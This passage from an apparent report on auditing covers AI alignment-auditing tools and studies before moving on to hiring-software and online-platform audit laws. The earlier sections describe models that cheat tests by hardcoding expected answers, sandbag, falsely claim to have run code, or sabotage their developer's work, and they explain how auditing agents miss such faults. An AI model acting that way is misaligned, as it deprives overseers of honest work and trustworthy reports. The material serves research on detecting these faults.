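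An agent may not think of the right explanation even when it has the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model cheated.

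An auditor should test the complete procedure, including whoever will read the output, because an auditor may miss deception even with a tool that can detect it.

### Automated auditors

Developers already use such agents on real models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced three. An investigator agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, and warned that the result might not be representative. A second agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted faults, but a person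 had to review the transcripts.

Anthropic later released Petri, a free program that automates much of this work. An auditor model receives a short scenario and acts it out with the target, playing the user and making up the results of software tools. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else. The program then analyses the transcripts to find the most interesting ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once, giving 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic also made the scenarios more realistic, which led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. However, the changes also caused some targets to overlook the subtler opportunities to misbehave.

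Petri's scores can rank models, but they aren't detection rates, because their absolute level depends on the choice of scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a real pre-release audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. Anthropic's usual auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models. He judged them all correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below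 50% for the benign models.

The agent alone would have found only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This check takes little work, and any auditor who uses an agent should do it.

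Five correct verdicts still leave considerable doubt about an auditor's accuracy. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs has about a 5% chance of catching three out of three, and one who wrongly flags 78% of sound models has about a 5% chance of clearing two out of two. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the experiment provides no evidence about models that do.

### Newer tools for reading a model

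*Natural language autoencoders* turn a model's activations into sentences that an auditor can read. One model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the hidden-objective game, this time with agents that had no access to the training data. The agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals.

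The improvement matters because the earlier successes had depended on clues in the training data, which a natural fault might not leave. But an auditor with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The researchers also had to choose an auditor model that didn't know about the original game, which will get harder as more models learn from published research on auditing.

The descriptions can also be false. In an example from Anthropic, one mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can check that kind of claim against the text, but can't check a claim about the model's motives that way. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer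 training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks even while the reconstructions kept improving. Compute also limits the tool's use, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own faults. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy report its behaviour. On AuditBench, agents with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the lead may be small.

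The add-on also gave some signal on the two models from the sandbagging game. It described sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor who had thought there was a 5% chance that a model was sandbagging should raise that estimate only to about 10% after one such response. The add-on worked less well on faults that the model already had before the researchers started making copies, which is the situation an auditor of a frontier model will usually face. In a test of two such faults, it reported them 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers planted the same faults afterwards.

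### What a verdict should change

To interpret an auditor's verdict, a reader needs the auditor's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common the fault was before the audit. If 5% of models have a certain fault, and an auditor detects 75% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, then about 28% of the models it flags have the fault.

Out of 2,000 models, 100 would have the fault and 1,900 would not. The auditor would flag 75 of the faulty models and 190 of the sound ones, so only about 28% of the 265 flagged models would have the fault. The auditor would clear the other 1,735 models, including 25 with the fault, so a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.4%.

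| Fault present beforehand | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 10% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 75% | 1% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 75% | 10% | 76% | 11% |

Most alarms in the first case are false, even though the auditor is fairly good. A developer that cancelled a release after every alarm would usually cancel a sound model, and would probably soon stop listening to the auditor. An alarm should trigger a second investigation by a different method. If the second method has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of a fault from 28% to about 75%. Running the same tool again adds much less, because a harmless oddity that caused one false alarm will probably cause another.

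Reducing false alarms makes an alarm more believable but hardly changes the meaning of a clean result, which depends more on the detection rate. If an auditor detects 30% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 3.9%. An auditor that hasn't measured its detection rate can't tell readers how much a clean result should reassure them.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

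These rates come mostly from planted faults, and natural faults may be different. A behaviour that grew slowly over months of training may be spread through the model in ways that a few hours of extra training don't reproduce. If planted faults are easier to find, the games make auditors look better than they are.

Good evidence shows that the method of planting a fault matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small models using seven training techniques. How easily tools could read the fault from a model's internals depended strongly on the technique. The fault was often harder to read when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal post-training than when they added it afterwards, as is usual.

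Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault often damages the rest of the model. In one published set of models, ordinary chat quality fell to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural the reasoning looked fell to 47%. One simple tool for reading a model's internals worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability, so testing it on damaged models could make it look worse than it is. An auditor therefore can't correct for the problem by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

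The sandbagging game may make auditing look harder in some ways and easier in others than it would be in practice. Its red team was trying to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, so its sandbaggers could be harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. But full performance may be easier to restore in a model trained to respond to a trigger than in one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

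Failures on easy cases are informative even when the test is imperfect. An auditing agent that misses two out of three models engaged in open sabotage shouldn't work alone on a model that might be hiding something. Defenders of the games can therefore argue that an imperfect test is better than none, but their argument gives little reason to trust a high score, which is what an auditor would want to advertise.

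A better reply is to improve the planted models. Wang and colleagues propose checking that each one keeps its general knowledge and chat ability, and that its reasoning and activations resemble the original's. They also suggest blending the altered weights with the original ones to limit the damage. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted models, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier model.

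Researchers can also use faults that nobody planted, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did in November in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method trains a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model already prone to the behaviour will learn it faster. They first tried it on five pairs of models that differed only in a planted fault. The method told the paired models apart, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do.

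Kane and colleagues then tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found this habit, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. This is stronger evidence than a planted fault alone, because the habit arose naturally and the comparison included behaviours that the model apparently lacked. However, the auditor must already suspect the right behaviour, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

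The July attack on Hugging Face is another natural case. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the agents' behaviour in tests. Standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the behaviours involved. The researchers reproduced them only because they knew what to look for, which an auditor working before the attack would not have known.

Known natural faults are also a biased sample, because some method or accident has already exposed them. An auditor could find all of them and still miss kinds that nobody has noticed. Only planted faults can test whether an auditor would find a kind of fault that has never been caught.

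### A more convincing test

The best design would combine planted and natural faults. Several red teams would plant faults by different methods, and an organisation other than the developer would add models with natural faults that are not yet public. The test would also include sound models with harmless oddities, matched to the faulty ones in ability, and the organisers would check that auditors can't spot the altered models from damage caused by the alteration. The auditors would get the same access and time as in a real audit, and would not know how many models were faulty. They would have to describe each fault and support the description with evidence, because a developer can't learn what to fix from a lucky guess.

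The test also needs far more models than most games have used. An auditor that finds every fault would need to face at least 11 faulty models to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 75%, because 0.75¹¹ is about 4%. To show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10%, it would need to clear 29 sound models without a mistake. Both numbers would rise if the auditor made any error or if the models resembled one another. The sandbagging game took 48 person-hours per model, so 40 models would take 1,920 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. That is affordable for an industry whose audits may cost $1 million each, particularly if several auditors take the same test.

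Auditors who know they are being tested will look harder than they would in a routine audit, and will expect to find something. To avoid this, a developer could occasionally substitute an altered model in a real audit, with a third party keeping a record of what was changed. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. The auditor would agree to these tests in the contract without knowing when they would happen, and would be told about any alteration before publishing anything about the developer.

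## What earlier audit laws achieved

Two laws outside frontier AI have run long enough to judge what happens when audits are compulsory, which voluntary audits can't show. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. Judging each law means asking whether the audits happened, whether they were sound, and whether companies changed their conduct. These questions need separate answers because a company can commission an audit that tests almost nothing, or receive an excellent one and ignore it.

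### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, such as a program that ranks CVs. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of an algorithm. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

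The auditor mainly calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although the employer may be breaking discrimination law.

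The calculation is simple, but the result depends on which data the auditor uses. Auditors can pool the records of many employers that use the same tool, so the pooled ratio may look acceptable even if the ratio at a single company is poor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit can also leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

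### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer without an audit on its website may therefore have no such tool, have one that it considers exempt, or be breaking the law. Compliance was 100% if only the 18 employers with audits used covered tools, and less than 5% if all 391 did.

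The city could solve much of this problem by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement, with a short reason, that it uses no covered tool. Some statements would be false, but an inspector could check a sample of them.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really be that fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

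In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one. The auditors had in effect rechecked the department's work, and the gap is far too large to put down to differences of judgement.

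The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear about few breaches. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller also criticised the department's reviews of the bias audits, and that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

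Some audits took place in New York, but nobody knows what share of the required ones were done. There is little evidence on whether they were sound, because the law has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under the law and list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, but they have also seen more such audits than most people. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller measured whether hiring became fairer.

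### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the biggest services, designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the rules for these audits. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and algorithms.

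The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, as in a full financial audit. It judges each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

The audits required by the Digital Services Act took place, with a few exceptions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the verdicts in the first two rounds. By December 2025, two services, Temu and XNXX, had not published the reports they owed for the second round.

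| Round | Services with published audits | Overall opinion negative | Verdicts on single obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 84% | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
| 2025 | 23 | 83% | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |
| 2026 | Not all published by 1 December | No tally yet | No tally yet |

Readers can learn very little about a company from its overall opinion, because almost any service will fail at least one obligation. A service with 60 obligations and an independent 3% chance of failing each one has an 84% chance of a negative overall opinion.

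Verdicts on single obligations are more informative but hard to count. Zornetta's table of the first round contains 39 negative verdicts out of the 1,195 that auditors gave, or about 3%, while KPMG reports 11% for the same 19 services. The two may have divided up the obligations differently, since most first-round reports had no summary table. The difference between their counts is larger than the improvement KPMG found between rounds.

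### Criteria written by the audited company

The first-round audits found faults. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's public report. Deloitte couldn't verify LinkedIn's figures because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced them. An auditor who read only the published reports would have missed both problems.

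The auditors did much worse on obligations that required them to interpret the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook mostly copied its criteria from the act's wording and added the company's own definitions. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so it could check whether Facebook followed this definition but not whether it was too lenient.

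According to Zornetta, the big audit firms had already warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make the results hard to compare and could compromise auditors' independence.

The testing was also thin. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. Large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on. Anyone with a phone could have tested this, but EY's report didn't mention it. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, which are a main source of the risks the act is meant to reduce.

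The act's most ambitious provisions, Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections, public health or children. Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed. For instance, a platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular launch should have had an assessment.

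In the auditors' defence, nobody had audited these obligations before, and the Commission wanted a high level of assurance but had provided no benchmarks. Without benchmarks, an auditor can either invent a standard or check only procedure, and a firm worried about lawsuits will check only procedure. But the published verdict was "positive", which most readers will take to mean that the platform manages its risks well.

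### X changes its auditor

The European Contact Group, the auditors' industry group, advised its members not to give an opinion in many cases that the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen and a later ruling could contradict them. In the first round, auditors therefore gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risks. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows this. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, so readers had no audit opinion on a company where they particularly needed one.

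FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give verdicts on obligations the Commission was investigating. It was the only first-round auditor to issue negative verdicts on systemic risk. X had, for example, claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no verdict on obligations under investigation.

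According to Zornetta, FTI gave X nine negative verdicts in the first round, nearly a quarter of the total for all 19 services. In the second round, KPMG gave it none. Part of the apparent improvement across the industry therefore comes from one company replacing its auditor. FTI's audit was also questionable on one point, because it found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data even though the Commission had already made preliminary findings that it did not.

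X broke no rule by switching auditors, and forcing companies to keep the same one would create other problems. A better rule would require the new auditor to state, for each of its predecessor's negative findings, whether the company had fixed the problem, disproved the finding or done nothing.

### What changed between rounds

Defenders of the audits argue that the first rounds should be judged as a foundation for later ones, because companies need time to build records and auditors need time to develop skills and common standards. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports "measurable improvements in compliance" between the first two rounds. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published figures that readers can use to test it.

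The defenders are right about the records. In the second round, most auditors added a table showing their verdict on each obligation, and KPMG found that platforms had established general frameworks for assessing risk. Regulators have also used the material. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities searched the first reports for the most prominent and recurrent risks. Even the companies' definitions are useful, because a regulator that knows Facebook allows seven violations a year can object to that number.

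There is less evidence that auditing has improved. KPMG found that auditors still disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. In the second round, only 32% of verdicts on whether platforms properly identify and assess systemic risks were plainly positive, and auditors reached no conclusion in another 18%.

The evidence on conduct is mixed. Negative verdicts on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%, and those on recommender systems, which had ranged from 13% to 25%, fell to zero. KPMG also reports that several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors. But negative verdicts on how platforms tell people the outcome of their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%.

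A verdict depends on the auditor's strictness as well as the company's conduct, so the falls and rises in negative verdicts don't by themselves show that conduct changed. Wikipedia went from no negative verdicts in the first round to the highest share of any service in the second, apparently with the same auditor. It seems unlikely that Wikipedia's conduct became so much worse in a year. KPMG also counted each verdict on Wikipedia's compliance with an article of the act as a verdict on every obligation in that article, so a single failure can be counted several times.

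Outside reviewers saw less progress than KPMG did. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' first and second risk assessments and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service to get a fully positive audit in 2025. MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) describes a July 2026 review by a coalition of digital rights activists and sex workers, which found that Stripchat fully met none of the coalition's own nine criteria for a good risk assessment. Those criteria may be stricter than the law, but the contrast shows that a positive audit means little without a shared standard.

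The third round of risk reports, which began to appear in late 2026, provides the best evidence so far that common criteria help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own procedures with those guidelines. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 using the service and of criminals recruiting minors. However, these are changes to documents, and Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't establish whether users are safer.

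Pornhub's case shows that even a firm audit does not always change a company's behaviour. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Nobody yet knows how much the audits themselves changed what platforms do. The EU has no randomly chosen comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment. Researchers could compare services just above and just below 45 million users, but the larger services also face other new duties and closer attention from the Commission. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 and TikTok's binding promises on advertising both came from Commission investigations rather than from an auditor's verdict.

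### The design choices that mattered

New York's law gave auditors a common calculation but let employers decide whether they needed an audit. The EU's law avoided that problem by settling who needs an audit, but it let companies supply many of the definitions.

| Design choice | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The employer decides whether its tool counts | The Commission designates services by number of users |
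| Criteria | One calculation for everyone, with no pass mark | Broad duties, often with the company's own definitions |
| Data access | Left largely to the auditor and the employer | A legal right to data, staff, premises and algorithms |
| Publication | A summary on each employer's website | The audit report and the company's response, with redactions |
| Enforcement | Few proactive checks; fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Investigations; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

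An audit law first needs a *clear trigger*, because without one nobody can tell whether a missing audit was required. The EU's threshold made it possible to identify Temu and XNXX as late, whereas Wright and colleagues could not say with certainty that any employer had broken the law.

Data access achieves little if auditors don't use it. The EU's auditors had a legal right to examine the platforms' algorithms but mostly declined to judge them. A law can require certain tests, not just permit them, and can forbid auditors from leaving gaps in their coverage of anything a regulator is investigating.

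Publication let outsiders discover most of the faults described here, including the contract in which EY agreed not to interpret the law. But publication works much better when the reports are in one place and one format. Investigators in New York had to search employers' websites one at a time, and Tech Policy Press, where Scott and Jahangir published their analysis, had to build its own searchable library of the EU reports.

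*Active enforcement* matters most when a company rejects its auditor's findings, as X and Pornhub both did. The auditor could do nothing more, because only the Commission can impose a fine, and it can take years to do so.

OpenAI will soon be subject to the same system. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first platforms published their audit reports about 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, ChatGPT's first report should appear in 2028. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, and it will also supply many of the definitions unless the Commission publishes benchmarks for chatbots before then.

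## Audit requirements for frontier AI developers

ChatGPT's audit under the Digital Services Act will cover the service that people in the EU use, not how OpenAI trains and protects its models. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to hire an auditor to examine their training and protection of models. Illinois has passed the first law that will require this, starting in 2028. Until then, developers are covered by disclosure laws in two other states, a European requirement to let outsiders test some models, and a voluntary commitment to the White House.

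| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House accord, with its December deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | A model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, from a developer that signed the code | A company's signature |
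| Subject | The company's compliance with its own safety framework and with disclosure rules | No audit; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments | The risks of one model | "Model safety" |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | Adequate access, information and time for the tests | Not set |
| Auditor's qualifications | Competence in frontier AI safety; no financial interest; no licence | None | Expertise in the risk, experience of testing, good security | Not set |
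| Publication | Redacted report and summary on the developer's website | The developer's own framework and reports | Report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Not set |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
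| Start | 1 January 2028 | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in New York | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

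The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other subjects, the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks from the company's internal use of its models.

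The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the yearly audit to Section 10, which requires developers to have and follow a framework, issue reports with new models, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported a serious incident within 72 hours or respected whistleblowers' rights, because those duties are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check on all the developer's obligations under the act.

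Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Checking for such statements could be the most useful part of the audit. An auditor who checked only compliance with the framework would ask whether Anthropic had surveyed its staff as promised. Checking for misleading statements as well would require the auditor to examine the evidence for Anthropic's claim that "none" of them thought the model had reached the threshold.

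The auditor's right of access covers "materials", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The act does not mention interviews or access to models, whereas the EU's platform audits give auditors a right to question staff and examine algorithms. An auditor can argue that running a model is "reasonably necessary", but the act doesn't specify who decides. An auditor would be wise to get interviews and model access written into the contract before signing.

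The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can stay, or require a cooling-off period before the auditor's staff take jobs at the developer. The report has to state whether the developer "substantially complied", assess its internal controls, list conflicts of interest, explain the methods, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which were written for company accounts, and the act sets no assurance level.

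The act also sets no penalties for auditors, even for signing a false report, though a client or prosecutor might have a case under other laws. A developer that skips its first audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, which is about the minimum cost of a level 2 audit.

Illinois avoids the main problem with New York City's hiring law, which was that outsiders couldn't tell who owed an audit. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. From 2028, anyone can compare that list with the published audits. They will have to allow for delays, because the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report.

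### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, traces this approach to a report on frontier AI policy that the state commissioned. The report also recommended third-party audits, and New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required them every year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither state's final law requires them.

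New York's final text retains two provisions on outside evaluation. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Their report on each new model must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that nobody outside the company was involved. Even that disclosure is useful, because a bank choosing between two models can ask why only one had outside testers.

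New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the law and issue rules. The act has been amended, so older summaries may be out of date. Levi and colleagues give its definition of catastrophic risk as harm to 100 people, but Morrison Foerster reports that the amended act uses California's definition, which has a threshold of 50.

### Laws about auditors

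California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors. SB 813 (reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also decide when to suspend an auditor, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or to have an audit.

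AB 1405 is stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without joining a public register, where people can also report misconduct. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. Accountants get a partial exemption, and complaints about them go to the board that licenses them. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars this only during the audit.

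SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register follows that definition, a nonprofit that only tests whether a model can help build a weapon won't have to register, but a firm that checks whether the developer ran that test will have to.

Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws.

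### External evaluation in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show compliance another way.

Developers that sign the safety part of the code agree to have independent external evaluators test each model, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluators only if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

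Each exception has a sensible purpose. The first avoids using scarce experts to test a slightly weaker copy of a known model, and the second allows releases to continue when nobody can satisfy the rule. But the developer decides, at least initially, whether either exception applies. The first requires comparing the two models' safety, which is much of what an outside evaluator would check. The second gives a developer little reason to help train new evaluators, because a shortage lets it release models without an outside evaluation.

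The duty is also narrower than an audit, because an evaluator can meet the code's terms by testing one model for one risk, without learning how the company makes decisions or what else it is training. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to fine companies for breaching these duties only since August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

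### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord has four points and relies on independent audits and internal controls within a system of self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

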